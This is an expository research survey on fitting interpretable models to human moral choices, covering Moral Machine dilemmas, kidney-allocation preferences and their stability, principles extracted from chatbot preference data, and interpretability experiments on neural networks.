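The simple model gives each type of character a value and adds up the values on each side. It then adjusts each total for any principles that apply, each with its own weight. If the totals are V_L and V_R, the predicted probability that a person saves the left side is

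e^(V_L) / (e^(V_L) + e^(V_R))

Equal totals give 50%, and a lead of one unit gives 73%. The starting version, the hybrid model, has 22 weights: one for each of the 20 types of character, one that penalizes any side the car can save only by swerving, and one that penalizes crossing illegally.

### Using the network to find missing principles

The usual way to improve such a model is to examine its largest errors, but in a very large dataset many of these are flukes. The hybrid model's largest error was on a dilemma in which the car was heading for four people, with a dog and three cats on the other side. It predicted that 11.5% of people would let the car hit the humans, but 99.4% of the 649 participants did. Agrawal and colleagues found 44 very similar dilemmas, in which only 11.3% to 25.5% of participants chose to kill the humans. The network predicted 16.8% for the original dilemma, which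 was probably closer to the true rate than the observed 99.4%.

They therefore compared the simple model with the network instead. Suppose f is the true share of people who would save the left side in a given dilemma, g is the simple model's prediction, and y is the recorded result, which is f plus random noise with variance σ². Then

average of (y − g)² = average of (f − g)² + σ²

Replacing y with the network's prediction removes the noise variance σ² but adds the network's own errors. The comparison improves once those errors matter less than the noise. That point is hard to identify, so Agrawal and colleagues instead used the point at which the network began to predict better than the simple model.

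Fitting a neural network to human moral judgments takes a lot of data. Guarini trained a network on cases of killing and letting die as early as 2006, but even the one he described in 2013 learned from only 59 cases. *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019), a pilot for the larger study, found that simple models beat the network on small samples. The network did better than them with more data, and its performance levelled off only beyond about 100,000 choices.

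The hybrid model's predictions differed most from the network's in dilemmas between a person crossing illegally and an animal crossing legally. The hybrid model tended to predict that the animal would be spared, because the penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally outweighed the person's higher value. Most participants spared the person, as the network predicted, so Agrawal and colleagues added a principle in favour of humans over animals. Another group of differences suggested a principle in favour of the young.

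Both were among the six dimensions that the Moral Machine's designers had varied across dilemmas, so the researchers added the other four: sex, fitness, social status and the number of lives. The next round added finer distinctions, such as those separating pregnant women or doctors from other people. The last two rounds combined these with the car's position and the crossing signal.

| Model | Accuracy | AUC | AIC |
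|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | 75.6% | 0.814 | 1.052 |
| Round 1: six dimensions | 76.0% | 0.823 | 1.021 |
| Round 2: finer distinctions | 76.4% | 0.825 | 1.019 |
| Round 3: two-way combinations | 76.4% | 0.829 | 1.003 |
| Round 4: three-way combinations | 76.8% | 0.830 | 0.999 |
| Neural network | 76.8% | 0.833 | 0.999 |
| Most common answer to each dilemma | 80.4% | 0.890 | – |

The last row is a ceiling, calculated by looking up how people answered each dilemma. It is somewhat too high because it is tested on the same answers it was calculated from.

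### Equal accuracy, different principles

All four enlarged models belong to the same Rashomon set if the set includes every model that scores within one percentage point of the network. The model from round 1 has 28 weights and six general principles. The model from round 4 has more than 200 weights and treats criminals, doctors and homeless people separately, so it is too large to be called a short rule set. Agrawal and colleagues stopped when the scores were closest to the network's, but they say the modeller decides when to stop.

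These four models are mostly elaborations of one another. A more distinct model came from an automatic method run for comparison. The method started with the hybrid model's features and their two-way and three-way combinations, and dropped those whose weights it couldn't distinguish from zero. One of the 181 that remained is the presence of a woman, a pregnant woman and a male doctor together on one side. The resulting model is 75.8% accurate, about one percentage point below the network.

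The two approaches also value the same characters very differently. In the round 4 model, a man is worth 0.339 and a dog 0.333, which is more than an old man (0.271). In the automatic model, a man is worth 0.692 and a dog 0.152. The round 4 model still strongly favours humans, mostly because of its separate principle about humans and animals. Someone who read only the values could conclude from the round 4 model that people care about dogs nearly as much as men, and from the automatic model that they care far less about dogs.

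Even the round 4 model can be written in more than one equivalent form. It has a weight of 1.034 for saving humans over animals, 0.828 for saving humans when the car is heading for them, and −0.207 for saving animals when the car is heading for them. Since the car is always heading for one group or the other, two weights could replace these three. Humans would get an advantage of 1.862 when the car is heading for them and 1.241 when it is heading for the animals. This version would make the same predictions without a general principle in favour of humans. The other principles seem to have the same redundancy, because in each case the general weight equals the difference between the two weights for the car's position.

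By the limit given earlier, two models that are each 76.8% accurate could disagree on as many as 46.4% of cases. This would require people to be unanimous on every dilemma where the models agreed and, given the 80.4% ceiling, to split about 58 to 42 on the others. Real participants weren't nearly that unanimous, even about killing four people to save four pets, so the true maximum must be lower, though accuracy alone doesn't show how much lower.

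### Evidence that separates the models

The table also gives AUC and AIC. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen case of saving the left side above a randomly chosen case of not saving it. It rises in every round, including round 3, where accuracy stays the same. AIC is lower, and therefore better, when a model gives high probabilities to the choices people made, and higher when the model has more parameters. It also improves in every round. These improvements are good evidence that the later models more accurately estimate how divided people are, but much weaker evidence that the extra principles are worth their complexity, because with millions of choices the penalty for parameters has almost no effect. As Agrawal and colleagues point out, the network had a better AIC than the hybrid model despite having over a hundred times as many parameters.

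They also compared predictions dilemma by dilemma, which is more informative than any overall score. The largest gap between the simple model and the network fell from about 43 percentage points at the start to about 28 by the fourth round. But in the five dilemmas with the largest remaining gaps, the two models still predicted opposite majorities, and the network's predictions matched what most participants chose. These dilemmas were rare, with a few hundred answers each, so they barely affected accuracy.

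The strongest evidence comes from three preregistered experiments with about 2,000 new participants. Each tested an effect that the comparison with the network had revealed.

- **Criminals.** People were less willing to save a criminal than another person when the alternative was a dog. With the car heading for a person who was crossing legally, 65% saved the criminal and 88% a homeless man. All 18 comparisons of this kind were statistically significant.
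- **Children.** Agrawal and colleagues expected people to excuse children for crossing illegally, but less so if an adult was with them. Three of the four differences they predicted were significant, and so was one of the eight they had predicted would not be.
- **Missing signals.** When there was no crossing signal, they expected people to treat a man or a large person in the car's path almost as if that person were crossing illegally, but not a woman or an athlete. All eight predictions held.

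The result about children is less certain than it appears from the count. In the Moral Machine data, 52% of people saved a boy who was crossing illegally with an adult, and 64% saved him when he was alone. The published table for the new experiment shows the reverse, with 71% saving him when he was with an adult and 64% when he was alone. Either the table's columns are swapped or the experiment found the opposite effect.

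The experiments confirm patterns in people's choices, so they can rule out a model that misses those patterns, but they can't distinguish between two formulations of a model that captures them. For example, Agrawal and colleagues think people exclude criminals from a protection they give to other humans. A model without this protection could predict the same result if it had a separate weight for each pairing of a type of person with an animal.

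Some of the six dimensions may reflect the questionnaire as much as the morality of the people who answered it. The designers generated many dilemmas in which the groups differed mainly in one attribute, such as age or sex, and a choice between a group of men and a group of women encourages people to choose by sex. Recovering the dimensions from the choices was still an achievement, because participants never saw them listed.

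The pilot shows how much the final model depends on when the modeller stops refining it. In the pilot, which used 12,478,340 choices, adding the same six dimensions raised the simple model's accuracy from 76.3% to 77.1%, compared with 77.4% for the network. Agrawal and colleagues concluded that the simple model rivalled the network, though they had already noticed the problem with criminals and planned to fix it next. The pilot's final model applies the principle of favouring humans over animals even when all the humans are criminals, whereas the larger study's final model treats criminals separately.

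### How people decide who gets a kidney

The Moral Machine pools answers from millions of people, so a model fitted to all the answers may not describe any one person's judgments. Studies of kidney allocation look at individuals instead. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public about which of two patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as the years of life they would gain, their dependents and their time on the waiting list.

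Ten of the 20 participants used thresholds or otherwise transformed a feature. For example, some cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many. Some participants worked down a ranking of features and decided based on the first important difference, while others gave each patient points and compared the totals. When Keswani and colleagues described several strategies, many participants said that weighing the features was closest to what they did, but they couldn't give precise weights.

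People also reached the same verdict for different reasons. In one comparison, one participant chose patient A for having a dependent and another for having waited longest, so a single answer couldn't show which rule either was using. Keswani and colleagues conclude that a model can be easy to interpret without matching how people decide. This applies to the usual choices, linear models and decision trees, because a linear model has no thresholds and a standard tree doesn't add up points.

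### Recovering known rules

Checking whether a model has found a person's real rule is hard because nobody knows the rule. To avoid this problem, Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, wrote rules based on the interviews and simulated five decision-makers who followed them.

1. Give one point for having dependents, one for gaining more years of life than the other patient, and one for waiting more than six years. Add some random noise to the difference in points.
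2. Prefer a patient with dependents, then the one who gains more years, then the one who has waited longer.
3. Add the number of dependents, the rounded-down logarithm of the years gained, and one point for waiting at least five years.
4. Compare the rounded-down logarithm of the years gained, then dependents, then waiting time.
5. Count how many features favour each patient.

Each simulated decision-maker answered 1,000 comparisons. Cousins and colleagues then fitted a range of standard models along with their own two-stage model, which first learns a score for each value of each feature and then adds up the scores. If h_i is the score function for feature i, the probability of choosing patient x over patient y is

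σ( Σ [h_i(x_i) − h_i(y_i)] )

where σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. A sudden jump in h_i represents a threshold, and a curve that flattens out represents diminishing returns. For real people, the model can also let one feature change how another counts.

They tested the same methods on 55 real participants from two earlier studies. The figures are average accuracy on comparisons not used to fit the models.

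| Method | Simulated | Study One | Study Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage model | 89% | 90% | 90% |
| Generalised additive model | 88% | 87% | 84% |
| Neural network | 87% | 89% | 86% |
| Random forest | 87% | 86% | 85% |
| Logistic regression | 85% | 90% | 89% |
| Decision tree | 82% | 83% | 79% |

For the first decision-maker, the learned scores jump at one dependent and at about six years of waiting, as they should. Neither the logistic regression nor the decision tree makes these thresholds easy to see. Logistic regression missed the form of the rule, yet its accuracy for this decision-maker was 74%, only two points below the two-stage model's 76%. The tree's accuracy was 68%. Cousins and colleagues plot the recovered rules but do not score how well each method recovered them, so accuracy is the only numerical comparison.

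The test also favours their model, because they designed the model and the simulated rules around the same kinds of shortcut. The exception is the fifth decision-maker, the only one for whom the two-stage model did not beat both logistic regression and the neural network. This decision-maker counts features, giving one point for a longer wait whether it is longer by one year or by ten. No fixed scores can reproduce this, because if going from one year to three is worth a point, and from three to five another, then going from one to five must be worth two. The model can therefore only approximate the true rule.

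Accuracy is even less help in choosing between models fitted to real people's judgments. Logistic regression ties with the two-stage model in Study One and is one percentage point behind in Study Two. In the two-stage model of one participant, extra years of life seem to matter only when a patient has no dependents, while the logistic model gives those years a fixed weight. The two models were 78% and 76% accurate, respectively, and each figure varied by four or five points between repetitions. The two-stage model fits better with what people said in interviews, which is a reason to take it seriously, but it predicts their choices hardly any better.

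### When people change their answers

Testing a classifier on a case where two rule sets disagree can show which one it follows, but a person may answer the same case differently on different days. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, the source of the real choices above, asked people about 60 pairs of patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks, with six of the pairs repeated in every session. In Study Two, participants gave their usual answer to the easy repeated pairs more than 99% of the time, but to the three controversial ones only 86% to 88% of the time. Only five of the 52 participants never changed an answer. If people give their usual answer to a pair 86% of the time, a fixed rule can match at most 86% of their answers to that pair.

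Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models on every possible pair of patients. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80% to 85% of pairs on average, depending on the study and the type of model. As a control, they fitted models to sessions from an imaginary participant who always followed the same ranked list of features. Those models agreed on only 88% to 90% of pairs, so disagreement between two models of a person doesn't necessarily mean that the person's rule changed.

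More than half of the apparent instability could come from fitting a model to only 60 answers. The control also demonstrates the Rashomon effect for a moral rule, since models fitted to answers from one unchanging rule disagreed on about a tenth of all cases. Models fitted to real participants' answers disagreed more, which suggests that some participants did change how they decided.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) supports this with a larger study of 404 people, who each completed three to five sessions. On average they changed their answer to a repeated pair 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the pair involved difficult trade-offs. Models fitted to sessions further apart in time agreed less, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). Small samples alone wouldn't explain this, because every session had the same number of questions.

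People with stable answers tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on, perhaps because they were tired or had worked out what mattered to them. The least stable group kept changing how much weight they gave each feature. Models fitted to individuals in that group had an error rate 16 percentage points higher than those for the most stable group, and in three of four tests their error rate grew with the number of questions since training. Keswani and colleagues ask which version of a person's preferences an AI system should follow. They think the answer depends on why the person changed, but the choices alone don't show whether someone had second thoughts or stopped paying attention.

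Choosing questions for their informativeness doesn't always help a model learn a person's moral preferences. In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) simulated people with known preferences and compared random questions with questions an algorithm chose as informative given the earlier answers. The chosen questions worked better when preferences were stable and the model had the right form. In simulations with ten features, when a person's preferences changed partway through, the chosen questions did no better than random ones and sometimes did worse, because the algorithm still relied on outdated answers. The chosen questions also lost most of their advantage when the person used a decision tree but the algorithm assumed a weighted sum.

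A network trained on such answers doesn't have this problem. It gives the same case the same answer every time, so there can be a definite function to find in it even if the person it learned from has no settled rule. But all the simple models described here were fitted to people's choices. To use one as an account of a network, someone would have to run both on the same cases and measure how often they agree (fidelity), because two equally accurate models can still disagree. Agrawal and colleagues' dilemma-by-dilemma comparison comes closest to this, and it makes very low fidelity unlikely for their final model. But they put their new dilemmas to people, so the experiments don't show whether the network treats criminals and children in the same way.

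## Principles in words extracted from preference data

Models of kidney allocation and self-driving cars start from features that a researcher listed in advance, but a choice between two pieces of writing comes with no such list. Chatbot companies collect many of these choices by showing people two answers to the same request and recording which one they prefer. They use the choices to train and rank their models. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) use a language model to propose the principles behind such choices in plain English.

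A constitution here is a short list of principles. The term comes from constitutional AI, a training method in which developers write the principles first and a model judges answers by them. The inverse problem is to start from the judgments and find a list of at most n principles that lets a language model reproduce as many of those judgments as possible.

### From choices to a constitution

The program has five steps.

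1. It shows a language model one pair of answers and the human choice, and asks for short rules that might explain it, such as "select the more polite output". It does this for every pair.
2. It groups rules with similar meanings. To do this it uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that come out similar for similar texts.
3. It keeps one rule from each group, picked at random.
4. A language model applies each remaining rule to every pair and votes for the first answer, the second or neither.
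5. The program drops rules that don't help or that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs. It ranks the rest by right votes minus wrong votes and keeps the top few.

A language model then receives the finished list and chooses between the answers in each pair. *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment* (2025) reports that the first step often produces principles tailored to a single pair, and that the random pick in the third step can leave one of these to represent its whole group. The paper proposes keeping the principle closest to the group's centre instead.

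Findeis and colleagues first tried the program on 30 artificial pairs built from three known preferences: cats over dogs, one T-shirt colour over another, and lemon ice cream over raspberry. Over six runs, the judge matched 87% of the labels on average with a constitution and 38% without one. The lists from the best, median and worst runs all include a principle about cats. For the ice cream, the best list has lemon, the median list has "a citrus flavor option" and the worst has "a tangy treat". For the T-shirts, the best list has blue, while the worst has "stability and confidence in clothing choice". (The paper gives the rule as green over blue, but a list that favoured blue scored 97%, so the labels almost certainly favoured blue.) The different wordings may work equally well on these 30 pairs, but a tangy raspberry sorbet would fit "a tangy treat" and not the principle that specifies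 lemon.

### What the method can't show about people

Findeis and colleagues write that a well-performing constitution is rarely unique, citing Breiman's Rashomon effect. A principle that reproduces people's choices may not be one that anybody used, but they think it can still be a useful warning. On AlpacaEval, a collection of choices between answers to general instructions, three of six runs produced principles favouring wordy or redundant answers. The people choosing probably weren't looking for redundancy, but a chatbot trained on their choices could still learn to pad its answers.

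A harmful principle in a constitution can reveal a problem in the data, but its absence does not rule the problem out, because a harmful principle can fit the data without appearing in the constitution that the program finds. When several constitutions fit a demographic group's choices, someone could also abuse the method by publishing the least flattering one as the explanation of how those people think. The software therefore displays a warning with every constitution it generates.

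How much the lists vary seems to depend on the data. Findeis and colleagues ran the program on two regional groups from PRISM, a collection of conversations about values and controversial topics. For the first group, the judge matched 77% of choices, and the best, median and worst lists all include principles favoring concise answers without repetition. For the second, it matched only 61%, and the principles cover topics as varied as mindfulness, advanced technology and "freshness and deliciousness". Two groups are too few to establish a pattern, but the theory predicts this difference, since more rule sets can reach a low accuracy than a high one.

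A judge can also score well without help from the list of principles, or constitution. On AlpacaEval, the language model GPT-4o matched 72.6% of choices with no constitution and 68.5% with one, so the second figure is weak evidence for the principles. When Findeis and colleagues reversed every label, GPT-4o matched 27% without a constitution and 66% with one, so the constitution clearly improved agreement in that test.

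### One list, several ways to apply it

Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* that a list of principles isn't yet a rule for making decisions, because it doesn't specify what to do when principles conflict. The list "Avoid harm, respect consent, don't deceive" could summarize either rule set A or rule set C, which disagree about deception that someone has consented to.

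They used six language models to extract constitutions of 30 principles from three datasets (AlpacaEval, PRISM and Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two chatbots). They then kept the principles fixed and varied the method of combining them. One method gives a judge the whole list, and the others use each principle's separate votes. A majority vote counts the votes, while a priority vote follows the applicable principle with the best record. The last two methods learn how to combine the votes, one using a single decision tree and the other a large collection of trees. The figures below are averages on held-out comparisons over the 18 combinations of dataset and model.

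| Method | Accuracy, original principles | Accuracy, refined principles | Agreement with judge, original | Agreement with judge, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 64.5% | 65.5% | – | – |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% | 73.4% | 78.4% |
| Priority vote | 60.1% | 62.5% | 71.0% | 75.2% |
| Collection of trees | 61.3% | 64.6% | 72.8% | 76.5% |
| Single decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% | 67.3% | 74.8% |

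Clifford and colleagues tested each candidate principle on a small sample and discarded the worst. They showed a language model where the middling ones had succeeded and failed, and asked it for better versions. Many of the refined principles contain exceptions, such as a preference for complete information "unless excessive detail obscures accuracy". This is consistent with McDowell's view that moral judgement cannot be fully captured in general rules.

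With the original principles, the judge and the majority vote disagree on 26.6% of comparisons. Only two answers are possible, so one method must be right whenever they disagree. Their accuracies imply that only the judge is right on 15.2% of all comparisons and only the majority vote on 11.4%. With refined principles, they disagree on 21.6% of comparisons, and each is right in about half of those cases. Two ways of applying the same 30 sentences can thus have nearly equal accuracy but give different answers in more than a fifth of cases.

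One remedy is to write down how the principles combine. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) used a language model to turn the constitution Anthropic publishes for its Claude models into 329 separately scored items. They fitted weights for 89 of these and used the weighted sum as an answer's total score. When they changed the weights on liberal and conservative argument, the models they trained on the new totals shifted politically in the expected direction, even on topics left out of training. The weights specify how to combine the scores, but a language model still has to score each item, and a different model might have drawn up different items.

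### One principle, several readings

Clifford and colleagues also had all six models apply the same 60 original principles. When two models both treated a principle as applicable, they agreed on which answer it favoured 72.2% of the time, compared with 73.0% for refined principles. (The paper's list of contributions gives 73.0% for the original principles, but its tables and main text give 72.2%.) Random choices between the two answers would agree 50% of the time, and one model repeating the task agreed with itself 80.5% of the time.

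That last figure is surprisingly low, given that Clifford and colleagues had set the models' randomness to zero. A researcher who uses a commercial chatbot as the classifier or the judge therefore can't count on getting the same verdict twice.

Much of the disagreement between models comes from the weakest one, GPT-5.4-nano. Without it, average agreement on the original principles rises from 72.2% to about 75%. On the refined principles, DeepSeek v3.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o agreed with one another 80% to 81% of the time, about as often as the average model agreed with itself, though each of the three pairwise figures is uncertain by more than ten points. All six models are older or smaller than today's best, which may disagree less. Even perfect agreement between models wouldn't show that the people who made the choices would read the principles the same way.

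An earlier test by Findeis and colleagues had a similar result. They gave two Claude models a constitution that GPT-4o had written for the reversed AlpacaEval labels. GPT-4o matched 70% of the labels with it, and the Claude models matched 59% and 60%. The researchers found this promising because both Claude models did much worse without the constitution, but even with it they scored about ten percentage points lower than GPT-4o.

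### Different lists, similar accuracy

Clifford and colleagues compare two constitutions extracted from PRISM, one with DeepSeek v3.1 and one with GPT-4o-mini. When each model applied its own constitution, DeepSeek matched 65.7% of held-out choices and GPT-4o-mini matched 66.0%. The first ten principles in the DeepSeek constitution include understanding the user's concern, focusing on relationships and staying in character. The first ten in the GPT-4o-mini constitution include inviting the user to say more, giving practical advice about cash flow and not mentioning earlier failed recipes. Few of these principles are moral, although PRISM focuses more on values than the other two datasets do.

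They picked this pair because the accuracies were nearly equal, so it shows that such a tie can happen but not how often. The tie also depends on the judge. By majority vote, the DeepSeek list matched 65.2% of choices and the other 60.8%, though with only 400 comparisons that gap could be chance. Principles about recipes and cash flow can't decide many conversations, so each judge probably relied heavily on its own preferences. If so, equal accuracy is poor evidence that both lists explain the choices.

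The same pool of candidate principles can yield quite different constitutions. Choosing principles one at a time to improve the majority vote produced a varied constitution, while choosing those with the best individual records produced one full of near-duplicates. The two constitutions differed in accuracy on held-out comparisons by about a percentage point or less, whether the predictions came from the judge or the majority vote.

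Two constitutions that are each about 66% accurate could in principle disagree on as many as 68% of comparisons. Running the same program on a moral classifier's verdicts would remove the noise in people's choices, but fidelity would still depend on how consistently a judge applied the written principles.

Asking people which principles they prefer may not settle the choice either. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) compares principles extracted by Findeis and colleagues' method with principles drawn from people's stated reasons and values. When participants rated 20 principles one at a time, the two kinds did not differ significantly in personal preference or on six of seven other dimensions. Factuality mattered a good deal when participants chose between whole constitutions, but it ranked tenth when they rated single principles.

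### Why a tree can't easily count votes

The low scores of single decision trees may have a mathematical explanation. Suppose d principles each vote for answer A or answer B, where d is odd, and the majority wins. Clifford and colleagues prove that a decision tree that always gives the same result must have at least

2^((d−1)/2)

leaves. A leaf can safely return A only after the tree has found (d+1)/2 votes for A, because otherwise the remaining votes could all go to B and reverse the result. At most (d−1)/2 votes are then still open, so the leaf covers at most 2^((d−1)/2) of the 2^d possible combinations of votes. Half of all combinations, or 2^(d−1), have a majority for A. Dividing this by the number that one leaf can cover gives the bound.

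For a majority vote over 31 principles, the lower bound is 32,768 leaves, but the actual minimum is about 601 million. That is the size of a tree that stops as soon as one side has 16 votes, and because the votes are interchangeable, checking the principles in a different order can't make it smaller. A priority vote over 31 principles needs only 63 leaves, even if principles can abstain.

Yet "follow the majority" is a very short instruction, and it is also very simple as a weighted sum, since every weight is the same. With the penalty of 0.01 per leaf that Xin and colleagues often used, 32,768 leaves would add about 328 to a tree's score, while its error can never add more than 1. A complete list of good small trees would therefore leave out the majority rule however well it fitted. Choosing the simplest of several rule sets thus requires choosing a notation first.

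As this would suggest, the trees learned with refined principles agreed with the priority vote on 95.5% of comparisons and with the majority vote on 83.7%. A reader of such a tree might conclude that people rank their principles by importance, but the pattern may just come from the limit on the tree's size.

### Learned features

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, subtract the embedding of one answer in each pair from that of the other and train a sparse autoencoder on the differences. This small network has to rebuild its input from a few active features, here about four out of 32 for each pair. A language model describes each feature from examples where it is strong, but it isn't asked to guess why someone preferred an answer. The researchers discard descriptions that don't predict the feature's values on other pairs. They use people's choices only after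 this, to estimate how much each feature affects an answer's chance of being preferred, with length held constant.

Averaged over five datasets, the features predict choices with an AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a large network trained for the same task and 0.5 for chance. By Movva and colleagues' calculation, the features capture 67% of the network's advantage over chance, but only 30% on HH-RLHF, a dataset about helpful and harmless answers. The remainder leaves plenty of room for other explanations.

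The features look fairly stable. Two training runs on HH-RLHF with different random seeds produced closely matching descriptions, as did a run with a different embedding model, though Movva and colleagues show only a handful of matches from one dataset. The number of features still depends on a limit the researchers choose. On another dataset, Community Alignment, a limit of 32 gave 24 distinct features and a limit of 128 gave 72. Across the datasets, the larger limit did not improve prediction.

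They also compared their top ten features on each of five datasets with the top ten principles from Findeis and colleagues' method. Forty-three of the 50 features and 28 of the 50 principles significantly predicted people's choices. When they put features and principles into the same model, 34 features and 21 principles remained significant, so each method captured information that the other missed. Visitors to Chatbot Arena tended to vote against answers that refused a request, often in favour of unsafe ones. This was the strongest preference there, and none of the principles captured it.

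Movva and colleagues then reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where this feature was strongest. A network trained on the altered data scored 46.2% on a safety test, up from 8.9%. Guessing would score 25%. This is good evidence that the feature identifies choices that affect what a network learns, but not of why people made those choices, and Movva and colleagues say their features may not be the causes. Some people in Community Alignment wrote down their reasons, and a language model classified 60.4% of these as matching at least one active feature, compared with 33.3% for features picked at random from the inactive ones.

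In the same dataset, emphasising environmental sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 percentage points. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability had little to do with what people had asked. Indifference to the environment is a less likely explanation, since 75% of the participants described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. In such cases, "avoid mentioning sustainability" and "stick to the question" favour the same answers, so a network trained on these choices might have learned either principle. The two would conflict if somebody asked how to reduce a household's emissions.

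## Experiments on what networks compute inside

When two principles conflict in some possible case, a researcher can run the network on that case and see which principle its verdict matches. Rule sets A and B never conflict, so any evidence for one over the other has to come from how the network reaches its verdicts. This is unusually easy to study in networks, because a researcher can read every number a network computes, change some of them partway through and see what happens to the verdict. Such experiments can rule out many accounts of how a network works, but so far they have rarely narrowed the possibilities to one.

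### Circuits and interchange interventions

For each case, every unit in a network computes a number, called its activation, and passes it to other units. A circuit is a subset of the units and connections that leads from the inputs to the output. Researchers usually look for a small circuit that still gives the network's answers after they remove everything else.

An interchange intervention combines two runs of a network. The researcher first runs the network on one case, the source, and records the activations of a few chosen units. They then run it on another case, the base, but replace those units' activations with the recorded ones and let the network compute its verdict. If the units carry an intermediate result, the verdict should follow from the source's intermediate result and the rest of the base case.

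One can make the same swap in an explicit algorithm. The algorithm and the network are causally aligned if they give the same output after matching swaps, and the usual score is the share of all pairs of cases on which they agree. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) sets out the general theory behind such tests. The theory's goal is to find intelligible algorithms that faithfully simplify a network.

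In principle, swaps can distinguish A from B. A network using A might first compute whether there is harm without consent, then combine the result with deception. A network using B might first apply the lines about deception and consent, which decide some cases, then apply the harm line to the rest. For example, the base could be a punch in a boxing match and the source a harmless, honest act without consent. Both rule sets permit both acts but predict different results from the swap.

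| Rule set | Intermediate result | Boxing punch | Harmless act | Punch after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Is there harm without consent? | No | No | Permitted |
| B | What do the first two lines decide? | Permitted | Nothing yet | **Wrong** |

Under B, the swap removes the decision that consent had produced, so the harm line applies and the verdict is that the punch is wrong. The eight possible cases make 64 pairs of base and source, and the two hypotheses predict different verdicts for 28 of them. So no single group of units can match both hypotheses perfectly, but one group might match A while another in the same network matches B.

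### Listing every explanation of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual criteria single out one explanation. They trained networks on simple logical functions and kept them small enough for a computer to check each candidate explanation. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three units each that computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on.

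Méloux and colleagues searched for explanations in two ways. In the circuit search, they tested every circuit and kept those that computed XOR without error. They then assigned a logic gate, such as AND or OR, to each unit and kept every assignment consistent with the units' activations. This produced 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 assignments each, or about 45,500 explanations. In the algorithm search, they started from a formula for XOR and looked for units that matched its intermediate results under interchange interventions. They tried only two formulas on this network but found 159 perfect matches, including some for each formula.

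Their complete results for another XOR network help explain why there are so many readings. One of its units has three levels of activation, one for each number of inputs that can be on (zero, one or two). We can read the unit as "not both" or "neither", depending on where we draw the line between the levels. A unit in the next layer has two readings that differ only if "not both" is false while "neither" is true, which no input can produce. An interchange intervention could create this combination by taking the two activations from different inputs, but the circuit search doesn't use interventions.

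The algorithm search is much stricter than the circuit search. On this second network, the circuit search found 114,230 readings, while the algorithm search tried 56 formulas and found 12 perfect matches, divided among four formulas. The comparison isn't exact, because the algorithm search allows fewer kinds of gate. The four formulas could reasonably be counted as one algorithm, because two of them use the same units and differ only in whether they treat a unit's output as, for example, "both" or "not both", and the other two add a step that never affects the answer. That algorithm would still have more than one possible location in the network.

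Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm search. No network had exactly one reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect match. Méloux and colleagues also varied the training:

- **More tasks.** Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four functions.
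- **Noisy inputs.** Noise cut the average number of perfect circuits from 52.3 to 28.6, but raised the number of readings per circuit from about 2,270 to 16,400.
- **Lower error.** Training until the error was much smaller modestly reduced the number of matching algorithms, but not the number of places where each one matched.

The problem didn't disappear in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 perfect circuits.

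Méloux and colleagues leave open whether an explanation has to be unique. For predicting or controlling a network, several explanations may serve equally well, just as physicists can use either the Lagrangian or the Hamiltonian formulation of mechanics. If uniqueness does matter, they think current criteria are insufficient. Preferring the smallest explanation wouldn't solve the problem, because they doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to reject a completely different account. They suggest requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out, and checking it against several criteria. The second suggestion may help, because Jenner, Garriga-alonso and Zverev (2023) showed in *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods* that three ways of testing such explanations each accept some that another rejects.

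### False matches

A network can spread an intermediate result over many units, so researchers often look for a "direction", which is a weighted combination of activations. The search must limit how complicated the combinations can be. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) shows that without such limits, any network can be aligned with any algorithm. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) defends causal abstraction as an account of what it means for a system to carry out a computation, but accepts that without these limits every network would implement every algorithm.

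*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that simple combinations can also mislead. One direction may distinguish two kinds of input without affecting the output, while another affects the output without depending on that distinction. A search that links the two can produce swaps that behave exactly as an algorithm predicts. For example, a language model might represent whether somebody consented but never use this in its verdicts. A search could still link the consent signal to a direction that pushes answers towards "wrong", which would make consent appear to determine the verdict.

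Sutter and colleagues found a match of this kind in Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B, for the step of carrying the one in two-digit addition. Their swaps changed the tens digit as expected. But when they removed the two directions involved, accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model hardly seemed to depend on them. They note that other parts of the model may have compensated. They suspect that steering, which means adding a direction to the activations to change an answer, can mislead in a similar way. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) uses steering to test whether moral directions affect what a model does. A positive result would show that a direction can change answers, but would be weaker evidence that the model normally uses that direction to judge.

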